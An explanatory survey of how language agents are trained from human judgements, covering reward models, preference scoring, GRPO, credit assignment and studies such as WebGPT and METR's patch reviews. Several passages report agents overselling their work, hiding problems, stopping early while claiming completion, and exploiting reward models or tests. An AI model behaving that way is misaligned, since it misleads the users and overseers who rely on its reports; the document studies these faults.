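# Training language agents to help people when only people can judge success

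## What does it mean to train an agent whose success only people can judge?

A language agent is a language model that acts over several steps, using tools or conversing, to carry out a task for someone. Developers train such agents largely by trial and error. The agent attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score, and training makes the behaviour that led to better scores more likely. This is easiest when a program can do the scoring, for example by checking the answer to a mathematical problem or running tests on code. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) notes that training on such scores has brought substantial gains in mathematics, logic puzzles and programming.

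Much of what people want help with has no such check. For these tasks, the score must come from people, directly or indirectly. Human judgements are costly to collect, differ between people and are sometimes wrong.

Suppose a person has a meeting tomorrow and forty documents to read first: minutes, contracts, long email threads, and two drafts of a budget. She gives an agent access to the files and the web and asks for a two-page briefing. The agent opens files, runs searches, drafts, cuts, and hands over the briefing. Training an agent to do this well requires a way to score what it wrote.

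### From a score to a change in behaviour

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from the rewards its actions earn. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing what to do next. Given everything that has happened so far, the policy assigns a probability to each possible next action. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that in an agent built on a language model, the model's parameters determine the policy, and the actions are mostly text. That text may be a sentence to the user or a command that opens a file.

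*Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) sets out the loop formally. At turn $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$, such as the contents of a file. It combines this with the instruction and the earlier steps into a context $h_t$, and samples an action $a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t)$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. The environment (here the file system, the web and the person) carries out the action and returns a reward $r_t$ and the next observation. The full record of one attempt is the trajectory $\tau$, and its rewards add up to the return $R(\tau) = \sum_t r_t$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to raise the average return of the policy's trajectories, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}[R(\tau)]$.

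For the briefing, nearly every $r_t$ is zero. The agent earns nothing for opening the right file and receives a single score at the end. Suppose it attempts the same briefing eight times. A typical algorithm compares each attempt's return with the average of the eight, then makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. If an attempt took sixty actions, the score doesn't show which of them earned it. Training therefore depends heavily on how well the score reflects the quality of the briefing.

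On a mathematical problem, a program can easily compute the reward by comparing the agent's final answer with a stored correct one. This is called a programmatic reward. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) lists the usual substitutes when no stored answer exists: feedback from people, models that have learned people's preferences, and labels from other language models.

Having a person score every attempt would usually take too long. If marking one briefing took an hour, one person working full time would need about five years to mark ten thousand attempts. Developers therefore collect a smaller set of human judgements and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict the judgement a person would give. These judgements usually record which of two answers a person preferred. The reward model then scores the attempts. This method is called reinforcement learning from human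 feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it in three steps: train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect preference data and fit a reward model to it, then optimise the language model against the reward model's ratings. Unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, nobody knows the true reward function at the outset, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes this the defining feature of the setting.

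The reward model supplies a proxy reward, a score that stands in for what people really want. Lambert calls this signal "at best a proxy objective". *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a recent example. Its developers could grade mathematics, multiple-choice answers and output format by program, but not open-ended helpfulness. They trained a judge model to compare responses in Hindi, Telugu, Tamil and Malayalam, and then trained the language model against that judge. The resulting research branch, which they did not release, no longer reliably answered in the language the user had requested. The judge had learned from another model's preference labels, and nobody had checked it against human speakers' preferences.

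### Crisp, fuzzy and hard to supervise

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic, proposed in a 2024 essay that tasks lie on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) restate the idea for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is good. The paper's examples are identifying the objects in an image and working out what a research paper implies.

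Those two examples differ in how reliably people can judge them. Hardly anyone disagrees about whether a picture contains a bus, and the task counts as fuzzy because people find it hard to write down what makes the answer right. But a reader may get the implications of a research paper wrong, and so may everyone else in her field. Bowkis and colleagues therefore distinguish fuzzy tasks that people judge easily from hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Their example is the luminiferous aether, a medium in which light waves were supposed to travel. Physicists widely accepted it in the nineteenth century and gave it up only after the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

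We can write a judge's rating of an output as $q + b + \varepsilon$, where $q$ is the output's real quality, $b$ is a systematic error that all the judges share, and $\varepsilon$ is a random error that differs from judge to judge. Averaging the ratings of $n$ independent judges shrinks the random error roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ but leaves $b$ unchanged. Researchers disagree about how much better methods can improve human judgement on tasks that people systematically misjudge. Leike reported in *Alignment is not solved* that Anthropic made little progress on such tasks in 2025.

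The briefing fits more than one of these categories. Bowkis and colleagues count writing among the fuzzy tasks that people judge easily, and this seems right for the prose, since the person who asked for the briefing can see at once whether the two pages read clearly. But if the briefing omits a clause in document 31 that will make the proposal fail, she can't notice the omission without reading the document, which is what she wanted the briefing to spare her. A colleague who knows the files would notice it immediately. Bowkis and colleagues use the term *relative* hard-to-supervise task for one that is easy for a domain expert to supervise but hard for a non-expert. They recommend such tasks for experiments because the expert's verdict can serve as the ground truth.

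A task without a programmatic check can still have wrong answers. The briefing, for example, would be wrong if it reported a superseded budget figure, even if its reader liked it. Some of the literature treats such tasks as matters of taste, which fits a poem better than the briefing. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, for instance, defines them by their subjective criteria and gives aesthetics and creativity as examples.

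### What a program could check in the briefing

A developer could write a program that checks a fair amount:

- that the briefing fits on two pages and arrived before the deadline
- that every quotation occurs word for word in the file it cites
- that every figure appears somewhere in the source documents
- that the agent opened all forty files, which the trajectory records.

An agent could satisfy all four conditions with a briefing that nobody can use. It could quote accurately from thirty routine documents and omit the dispute that the meeting is about. It could copy a figure correctly from the wrong draft of the budget. Most of the work is choosing what to include. The right choice depends on who will attend, what the person being briefed already knows and what she hopes to get out of the meeting, and much of that information isn't in any file.

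The program also cannot compare the result with an answer key. Two good briefings on the same forty documents may have almost no sentences in common, so a comparison with one would mark down the other. Someone would also have to write a reference briefing for every training task before any comparison could be made. And the event that would show whether the briefing was useful doesn't take place until tomorrow.

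Agents already have faults that such checks would miss. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes systems that oversell their work, leave problems unmentioned, and stop early while claiming to have finished. It reports these faults mostly on larger and harder tasks, tasks outside routine software engineering, and tasks that a program cannot easily check. The account rests on one practitioner's experience, so it gives no rates for these faults. In the briefing task, an agent could open the last fifteen files, skim them, and write as though it had weighed them all.

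### Code that passes its tests

Software development offers the best evidence on how well a programmatic check can measure usefulness. Programmers routinely write automated tests, and the people who would have to work with an agent's code can also review it. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, has twice compared test results with reviewers' judgments.

In its *Research Update* (2025), METR gave 18 real issues from two large open-source projects, 15 from stdlib-js and 3 from hypothesis, to an agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The issues had taken human maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours each, 1.3 hours on average. The programmers who originally resolved them had written tests, which the agent did not see. Its code passed all the tests 38% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR then reviewed 15 of the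 agent's submissions by hand and found that none could be merged into the project's shared code without substantial further work.

Four of the 15 had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and one did not implement the core function correctly. METR estimated that fixing these four would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the original job had taken.

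Four is a very small number. METR's staff reviewed the work and made the estimates without the projects' maintainers. The agent ran on a basic set-up, and both projects hold contributors to stricter standards than much other software needs to meet. The comparison makes a gap between passing tests and being useful very plausible, but it doesn't establish how large the gap is.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) addressed several of these weaknesses. It used SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 real software issues on which automated tests decide success. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 AI-written patches covering 95 issues. The patches came from five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.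 The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

Along with the AI patches, METR gave the maintainers 47 human-written ones that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these human patches. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose patches the maintainers accept 34% of the time scores 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the automated grader's pass rate, compared with 35 points before it. Even with the adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

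Some of the rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other code or did not solve the problem in the issue. Test scores clearly improved from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, but the share of acceptable patches hardly rose. Many attempts that would earlier have failed the tests now passed them and were unacceptable only because of their code quality.

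METR also estimated each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes based on the automated grader's scores and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. These estimates are shaky because the benchmark's tasks vary little in length.

The gap itself is better supported, since it appeared in all three projects, from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest. It is much less clear whether the gap is widening, because the trend is not statistically significant when the comparison includes only models that led the field at their release. The reviewers worked without the automated checks they normally have, and newer models may do better. The agents also had only one attempt each, whereas a human contributor usually revises after a review. METR therefore does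 not claim that the agents cannot write acceptable patches, and it suspects that better prompting would remove many of the faults.

Tests are a proxy reward too, even in a field as well defined as programming. If they alone supply the reward, the agent earns nothing for readable code or good documentation. Human review covers more than tests do, but it is less consistent. The maintainers, who know their project well, approved only 68% of the patches that it had once accepted, although they rated about 85% of these patches as at least four-fifths of the way to being mergeable.

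### Three things "helpful" can mean

People may mean several things when they call an assistant helpful, and a maintainer who accepts a patch judges only one of them, the quality of the product. For the briefing, a good product is two pages that are accurate and contain what matters. People may also mean that working with the agent went well, because it asked one sensible question about the audience, took a correction without fuss and did not waste the evening. Or they may mean that the person was better off afterwards, because she went into the meeting prepared and did better there than she would have without the agent.

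An agent can easily do well on one of these and badly on another. It can be pleasant to work with but deliver a briefing with a gap in it, or deliver an excellent briefing after an hour of exasperating questions. Even a sound briefing can leave its reader less prepared than a quick look through the files would have, if she memorizes its two pages and cannot answer the first question that goes beyond them.

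Which of these a rating captures depends on who gives it and when. A paid rater who compares two briefings side by side has not worked with the agent and will not attend the meeting, so he can judge only the product, and only by reading it. A user who clicks a thumbs-up at the end of the session combines her impressions of the product and the exchange. Neither has yet seen what the briefing did for anyone, so a rating usually captures how good the product looks, influenced in the user's case by how the work felt. This fits Lambert's description of preference training as largely a matter of style and of subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

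Software projects leave records that let researchers compare the approval of a change with its results. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined fixes by coding agents that were meant to make programs run faster. Of 30 fixes that projects had merged, 18 delivered the improvement by the study's criterion, while 9 brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Of the 28 fixes that came with tests, 17 had tests that also passed on the unfixed code, so passing them was no evidence that the fix had worked.

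Merging is an imperfect record even of approval. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) inspected 717 agent submissions by hand and concluded that the outcome alone is a poor measure of an agent's performance, because projects reject submissions for workflow reasons unrelated to the code, and some merged work owes its success to a reviewer's feedback or repairs.

*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), the largest of these studies, followed 6,774 merged agent submissions and found that the odds of a later corrective fix were 1.62 times those for human submissions in the same projects. At the time of merging, the submissions that would later need a fix looked almost the same as the rest. The clearest warning sign was the number of separate commits, or saved changes, in the submission. The other signals the study measured would have given a reviewer little help.

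## How does a human judgement become a reward?

A person who compares two briefings produces a choice, but training needs a number for every attempt, including the thousands that nobody reads. Two papers set out clearly how developers get from one to the other. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on people's choices between short clips of behaviour. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used the same approach to train language models to summarise posts from the website Reddit. For the briefing, the pipeline would run as follows:

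1. The agent, which has usually first learned to imitate human demonstrations, writes several briefings for each of many sets of documents.
2. People read pairs of briefings on the same documents and choose the better one.
3. The developer fits a reward model to these choices.
4. The agent practises on many more tasks, and the reward model scores each attempt.
5. People judge fresh attempts by the improved agent, and the cycle starts again.

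Some judgements take much more effort than others. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors clips of one or two seconds, and the contractors took three to five seconds to make each choice. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to compare whole summaries and released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons. Comparing two briefings on forty documents would take far longer, so the reward model would have to learn more from each choice.

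### Turning choices into scores

The reward model usually starts as a copy of the language model. The developer removes the final layer, which predicts the next word, and puts in one that outputs a single number. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, then links these numbers to choices. If the reward model gives briefings A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

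$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

When the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and it approaches 100% as A's lead grows. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters so that it predicts the recorded choices well. For each comparison the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted, is

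$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2. The difference is 1, so the model predicts a 73% chance that the person prefers A. The loss is $-\log 0.73$, or 0.31, if she chooses A, and $-\log 0.27$, or 1.31, if she chooses B. Training then moves the two scores apart if she chose A and closer together if she chose B. The gradient is nearly three times as large for B, the less likely choice under the model.

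People sometimes click the wrong button even when one option is obviously better. Under the plain formula, a wrong click on a pair whose scores differ by 8 points produces a loss of 8, and a few such clicks can distort the fit. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time. This caps the predicted probability at 95% and reduces the loss from the same wrong click to about 3.

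Only the differences between these scores matter, since adding 100 to every score would leave every prediction unchanged. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0. The size of a difference reflects how reliably people choose one output over another, not how much better it is. A small improvement that every reader notices can produce a wide gap in scores. But if one briefing omits a vital clause and readers split evenly between it and a complete one because half of them miss the omission, the two will score about the same.

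### The penalty for drifting

The agent could now simply maximise the reward model's score. In practice, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the form that Stiennon and colleagues used, training maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[ r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right].$$

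Here $x$ is the task, $y$ is the agent's output, $r_\phi$ is the reward model, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. The fraction measures how much likelier the output has become since training began. The average of its logarithm over the agent's outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The constant $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If training has made a particular briefing a thousand times likelier, the logarithm is 6.9, and with $\beta = 0.05$ the agent loses about 0.35 points. Training will therefore make a briefing that much likelier only if the reward model scores it correspondingly higher.

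The reward model was trained on attempts by earlier versions of the agent, so its scores are most trustworthy on similar attempts. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes the penalty as a guard against the agent drifting into text that scores highly but is poor or even gibberish. Stiennon and colleagues also use the penalty to keep the agent's outputs varied, so that it does not settle early on one way of writing.

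The case for the drift penalty is weaker when a program supplies the reward, because there is no learned reward model for the agent to exploit. *Magistral* (2025), which describes training on mathematics and code, tested a version of the penalty that measured drift from a running average of the model's own weights. It reports that adjusting a limit on how much a single update can raise an action's probability was a simpler way to keep outputs varied.

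The penalty slows the agent's drift away from the kinds of attempts people have already judged, but it doesn't add judgements of new kinds, so the pipeline collects human judgements on new attempts. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons during training improved the agent's performance and stopped it from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. The iterative method in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) trains the reward model on new data from the current agent's outputs, mixed with 10% older data, and then measures later drift from that agent.

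*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tested whether a well-chosen penalty is enough on its own. Its method refits the reward model between rounds to correct for changes in the agent, and measures drift only from the previous round. Tuning $\beta$ improved ordinary training, but the corrected method still did better. In most of these experiments a second reward model replaced the human judges, so the result shows that the correction works with a judge that, unlike people, is consistent.

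### Comparing an attempt with its siblings

A score of 7 should encourage the agent if it usually earns 5 and discourage it if it usually earns 9. The advantage of an attempt is how much better it did than expected. A widely used algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), estimates the expected score with a separate network, typically about as large as the agent itself. *DeepSeekMath* introduced a cheaper alternative, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which is the comparison with the group's average already sketched for eight briefings. With scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

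$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose four attempts at a briefing score 6, 7, 7 and 8. The mean is 7 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Training makes every token (a word or part of a word) that the agent wrote in the fourth attempt more likely, including its searches and commands, and every token in the first less likely. The two middle attempts have no effect. Scores of 1, 2, 2 and 3 would produce the same update. *CoRPO* (2025) criticises the method because it can reward the least bad of several failures. This objection is weaker when the scores come from a reward model, because their zero point is arbitrary. *DeepSeekMath* also notes that comparing attempts within a group suits a reward model trained on comparisons.

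Because each advantage depends on the whole group, one misjudged attempt changes the update for all the others. Suppose the first briefing omits the clause in document 31 and deserves its 6, but it reads so well that it receives a 9:

| Attempt | Deserved score | Advantage | Score received | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (omits the clause) | 6 | −1.4 | 9 | +1.5 |
| 2 | 7 | 0 | 7 | −0.9 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 | 7 | −0.9 |
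| 4 (the best) | 8 | +1.4 | 8 | +0.3 |

Training now encourages the worst briefing more than any other, and the best briefing loses most of its encouragement. Training also discourages two adequate briefings that the judge scored correctly.

The effect can be larger when the judge can only pass or fail each attempt. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that each pass receives an advantage of $\sqrt{n^-/n^+}$, where $n^+$ is the number of passes in the group and $n^-$ the number of failures. If one attempt out of eight passes, it gets about 2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4. If all eight briefings are bad and the judge fails them all, the advantages are zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. But if the judge wrongly passes one, that mistake alone determines the direction of the update.

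A judge's random mistakes partly cancel out over many groups. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses a pass/fail judge who wrongly passes a fraction $\delta_{FP}$ of bad attempts and wrongly fails a fraction $\delta_{FN}$ of good ones. The average difference in advantage between good and bad attempts is proportional to $J = 1 - \delta_{FP} - \delta_{FN}$. If the judge wrongly passes 20% and wrongly fails 10%, $J$ is 0.7, so the agent still learns in the right direction, but more slowly. At $J = 0$ it learns nothing, and below zero it learns to favour bad attempts. Even when $J$ is above zero, mistakes may do more than slow learning. In the analysis in *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), an agent trained on randomly flipped verdicts still improves on the starting model but settles at a lower success rate than it would with accurate verdicts.

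Both analyses assume that mistakes occur at fixed rates regardless of what the attempt contains, but the rate of systematic errors depends on the content. If a reader doesn't notice that an attempt omits the clause in document 31, her verdicts on that kind of omission could be mostly wrong even if most of her other verdicts are right.

### One verdict for hundreds of steps

Even a perfectly accurate score doesn't show which of the agent's actions earned it. This is the credit assignment problem, and it gets harder as attempts get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on the problem in language models, reports that agents' attempts now run from 10 to more than 100 turns. In one software-engineering set-up, they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If the agent makes a fatal mistake at turn 3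 and works correctly afterwards, training discourages the correct work as much as the mistake.

In the briefing task, the agent might find the crucial clause in document 31 but ruin the briefing by copying a figure from the wrong draft of the budget. The low score then makes it less likely to open document 31 next time. Over many attempts, though, opening the right document should appear more often in good briefings than in bad ones, so training encourages it more than it discourages it. A pointless search appears about equally often in both, so the effects on it roughly cancel. This takes many scored attempts, and longer attempts contain more irrelevant actions, which add noise to the estimate of which actions help.

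A more direct way to find out what a step contributed is to return to the moment before it, try a different action, and compare the results. Zhang shows that this gives an unbiased estimate if the experimenter restores the situation exactly and continues in the same way after both actions. This is impractical for tasks that people judge, because testing one alternative to each of sixty steps in a single attempt would produce sixty more briefings, each taking an hour to mark. A developer can't always work out the answer from existing records either. Zhang constructs a case in which the same record is consistent with an action having helped or harmed, because something missing from the record affected the result.

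Scoring steps as well as results would help if somebody can judge the steps. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version for mathematics in which a trained model, called a process reward model, scores each step of a solution. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards, so a step gets no credit for good work before it.

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, found a way to score the steps of a search without anyone judging them. Each training question has a known answer. After every tool call, a frozen copy of the starting model estimates how probable that answer is, given what the agent has found so far. If $d_k$ is the remaining gap after $k$ calls (roughly, the negative log-probability of the answer), the next call earns

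$$\delta_k = \log \frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}.$$

A call that halves the gap earns $\log 2$, about 0.69, and a useless one earns nothing. These credits add up to $\log(d_0/d_T)$, where $T$ is the number of calls, so an agent can't raise its total by padding the search with extra calls. The full method spreads credit over a few neighbouring calls, because a search may narrow the gap only once the agent opens one of the results. It also keeps the ordinary verdict on the final answer.

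On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult searches over a fixed collection of documents, this training raised a small model's score from 7.2 to 35.6 and a larger model's from 8.4 to 42.6. These figures compare the models before and after training, so they do not show how much the step scores contributed, although Tao and colleagues also report that the agent began to improve earlier and learned faster. The method could not score our briefing because it needs the correct answer in advance.

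### WebGPT: judging the finished answer

Two early systems show what human judgement can do for agents at each end of this choice. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to answer open-ended questions by browsing the web. The questions came mostly from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The agent worked in a text-only browser with a few commands for searching, following links, scrolling, finding text on a page and quoting passages as references. It then wrote an answer from the passages it had quoted.

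The project collected about 6,000 demonstrations, in which people answered questions with the same browser, and about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers. A demonstration took around 15 minutes and a comparison around 10, so the comparisons alone took about 3,600 hours. Raters checked whether the quoted references supported each claim, without researching the facts themselves. They then rated the answers on several criteria and gave an overall preference. Training used only the overall preference. The developers also tried training the reward model to predict some of the other ratings, but this did not make it significantly more accurate.

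The reward model scored the finished answer, and a KL penalty applied throughout. No one judged the browsing directly, so a good search earned credit only through the answer it led to. To ease this problem, the developers had the agent write 15 more answers from the same references after each browsing session. Since the references were identical, differences in score came from the writing, not the search. This roughly halved the amount of experience the agent needed.

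Raters preferred the best system's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. That system was trained to imitate the demonstrations, without reinforcement learning. It wrote 64 answers to each question and submitted the one that the reward model scored highest. Raters preferred its answers to those of the purely imitative model 68% of the time. They preferred the answers of a model trained by reinforcement learning, which wrote only one per question, to those of the imitative model 58% of the time. Combining the two methods added little. Nakano and colleagues offer several possible reasons. Writing 64 answers uses much more computation and lets the system explore more websites before an answer is chosen. The reward model had also learned mainly from answers by imitative models, so it may have been less reliable on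 the answers that reinforcement learning produced.

WebGPT is good evidence that a reward model can learn what people value in an agent's finished work, but weaker evidence that one score at the end of a task can teach an agent how to search.

### DeepMind's interactive agents: judging the work as it happens

In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained agents in a simulated house and collected human judgements of the work itself. In each five-minute session, a person gave the agent spoken-style instructions or asked it questions. The agent might have to build a tower, put the tissue roll on the bathtub or say what colour something was. The person chose the tasks freely or from loose prompts, so no two sessions were alike and comparing them made little sense. Raters instead watched a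 recording of each session and marked the moments when the agent made progress towards its current goal or moved away from it. The project collected 5.1 million marks on 364,690 sessions, or about 14 per session.

To learn from these marks, the team used a variant of the Bradley–Terry model that it called inter-temporal. It compares two moments in the same session. The reward model assigns a utility $U(x_t)$ to everything that has happened up to time $t$. If a rater placed a positive mark between an earlier moment $t$ and a later moment $t'$, the model treats the mark as a preference for the later one, with probability $\sigma(U(x_{t'}) - U(x_t))$. A negative mark counts as a preference for the earlier one. The team skipped pairs of moments with both kinds of mark between them. The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility:

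$$r_t = U(x_{t+1}) - U(x_t).$$

The agent earns a reward as soon as it picks up the right object and loses one if it drops it. As in *TRACE*, the rewards add up to the final utility minus the initial utility. An agent that repeatedly picked up a cup and put it back would therefore gain nothing if the utility returned to the same level each time.

The agent first learned by imitating people, then by a mixture of imitation and reinforcement learning. In live sessions, people judged 89% of its interactions successful. This was 93% of the rate that human players achieved in the same role, and significantly better than imitation alone. Other agents, trained on six simple tasks for which a program could detect success, did well on those tasks but poorly in situations drawn from real interactions with people. This suggests that they learned too narrow a behaviour from the programmatic rewards.

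Repeating the cycle also helped, though the team tried this on only one kind of instruction, building towers. They collected 55,000 sessions with the imitative agent, trained a new agent on people's marks, collected another 66,000 sessions with that one, and trained again. Each round produced a better builder, and the agent from the second round outscored people on this task.

The agent was tested live with real people, but it practised against recordings of earlier sessions. The recorded person could not respond to what the agent did, so the agent had no chance to learn when a clarifying question is worth asking, an important limitation for agents that talk with people. The gains were also smaller for answering questions than for moving and handling objects.

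WebGPT and the DeepMind agents differ in too many ways for their results to show whether agents learn more from a verdict at the end or from marks along the way, but the trade-off is fairly clear. To give a verdict at the end, the rater has to recognise good work but doesn't need to know how to produce it. Marks along the way give the agent much more information about where it went right or wrong, but they depend on the rater recognising progress when it happens. A rater who watched the agent spend ten minutes on a dull appendix might well mark it as a waste of time, even if the appendix contained the clause that matters. Abramson and colleagues warn that such marks could make agents reluctant to take a step that looks like a setback, even when it is the only way to the goal.

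People could also teach an agent in ways other than pairwise choices and marks on a recording. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) lists demonstrations, corrections and spoken comments among these, and describes pairwise comparison as a very limited form of feedback. The paper also describes connecting more expressive feedback to the right actions as a challenge in itself. If a person says "You missed the dispute over the lease", the agent learns what was wrong with the briefing, but not whether it failed to open the file, misread it, or cut the passage from its final draft.

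### How recent agent training differs

According to Zhang, early RLHF mostly trained models on single replies of around 500 tokens, so one score covered a fairly short piece of text. Agents' attempts now routinely exceed 100,000 tokens. *Self-Credit* (2026) describes a typical current setup, in which the whole attempt earns a single reward of 1 or 0 and training uses GRPO.

WebGPT needed thousands of demonstrations because GPT-3 had not been trained to use its browser's commands. Tao and colleagues trained their search agents by reinforcement learning alone, with no demonstrations of the task. People have less to do in this kind of training as a result. WebGPT's contractors spent ten minutes comparing two answers, but a program now scores as many attempts as the developer can afford to run.

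That exchange works only for tasks with a stored answer. *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) reviews recent ways of assigning credit to individual turns and finds that they often rely on situations that recur across attempts, on learned estimators, or on outside judges. In the briefing task, two attempts rarely reach the same situation after the first few files. A developer would therefore need an estimator or a judge, and either would require some human evidence of which steps are useful.

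## What should people be asked, and how far do their answers agree?

Suppose the agent has written two briefings on the same forty documents. Briefing A reads smoothly but omits the clause in document 31, while briefing B is clumsier but includes it. A developer could ask a person for a mark out of ten, a choice between the two, a verdict on whether each briefing follows each of several rules, or a written critique. These kinds of judgement cost different amounts to collect, and a person who missed the clause can give most of them without anyone noticing that they missed it.

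### Four questions about one briefing

A rater can give a mark after reading a single briefing, so marks take little effort to collect. They also give some idea of how much better one briefing is than another. But people use the scale differently. One rater might give an 8 to any competent briefing, while another keeps 8 for the best she has read all year, so a two-point difference may come from the raters rather than the briefings.

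A choice between A and B avoids this problem, because a strict rater and a lenient one can both prefer B. But the rater now has to read two briefings, and if she picks A, the developer doesn't learn whether the difference was large, whether both briefings were poor, or whether she noticed the missing clause and thought it unimportant. Ranking more attempts at once produces more comparisons per reading. A ranking of four briefings contains six pairwise choices and takes four readings, whereas judging the six pairs separately would take twelve.

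A developer who uses rules might ask raters whether every figure comes from the current draft of the budget, whether the briefing names each open dispute, and whether it separates what the documents state from what the agent inferred. The answers show where an attempt failed. A rater who has to answer a question about open disputes is also more likely to look for them. But somebody has to write the rules, and the developer must decide how much each one matters. The agent also isn't penalized for a fault that nobody listed.

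In a written critique, people can point out faults that aren't on a list. For example, "The second page is fine, but you never mention the lease" identifies the problem and suggests the remedy. Critiques take the longest to write, and the developer still has to convert them into a form usable for training. Metz and colleagues point out that feedback in ordinary language is versatile but ambiguous.

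Reading a long document, such as a briefing, takes up most of the rater's time whichever question she answers, so asking her a few more questions about it adds little time.

### BASALT: several questions after one viewing

The MineRL BASALT competitions of 2021 and 2022 applied this to agents playing the video game Minecraft. The organisers described four tasks in words and supplied no reward function. The tasks were to find a cave, build a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it, pen a pair of animals beside a village house, and build a new house in the style of the village without harming the village.

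In the first year of the MineRL BASALT competition, contractors watched pairs of videos of two agents attempting the same task and said which had done better. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that the organisers needed thousands of comparisons before the ranking settled. The best entries succeeded far less often than people do, even at finding a cave, which the organisers had meant to be the easiest task.

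For the second competition, the organisers recruited judges through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and required them to pass a test of basic Minecraft knowledge. Judges also had to explain each choice in writing. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* that these explanations were very useful for catching careless work. The organisers threw out 417 answers, about one in eight, and kept 3,049.

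The organisers used TrueSkill, a rating system similar to Elo, to turn the comparisons into scores, which they put on a common scale across the tasks. Two expert human players averaged 2.17 and 2.43. The best entry averaged 0.73, an imitation baseline −0.32 and an agent that acted at random −1.35. The best entry was 1.44 points behind the weaker human and 1.05 points ahead of the imitation baseline.

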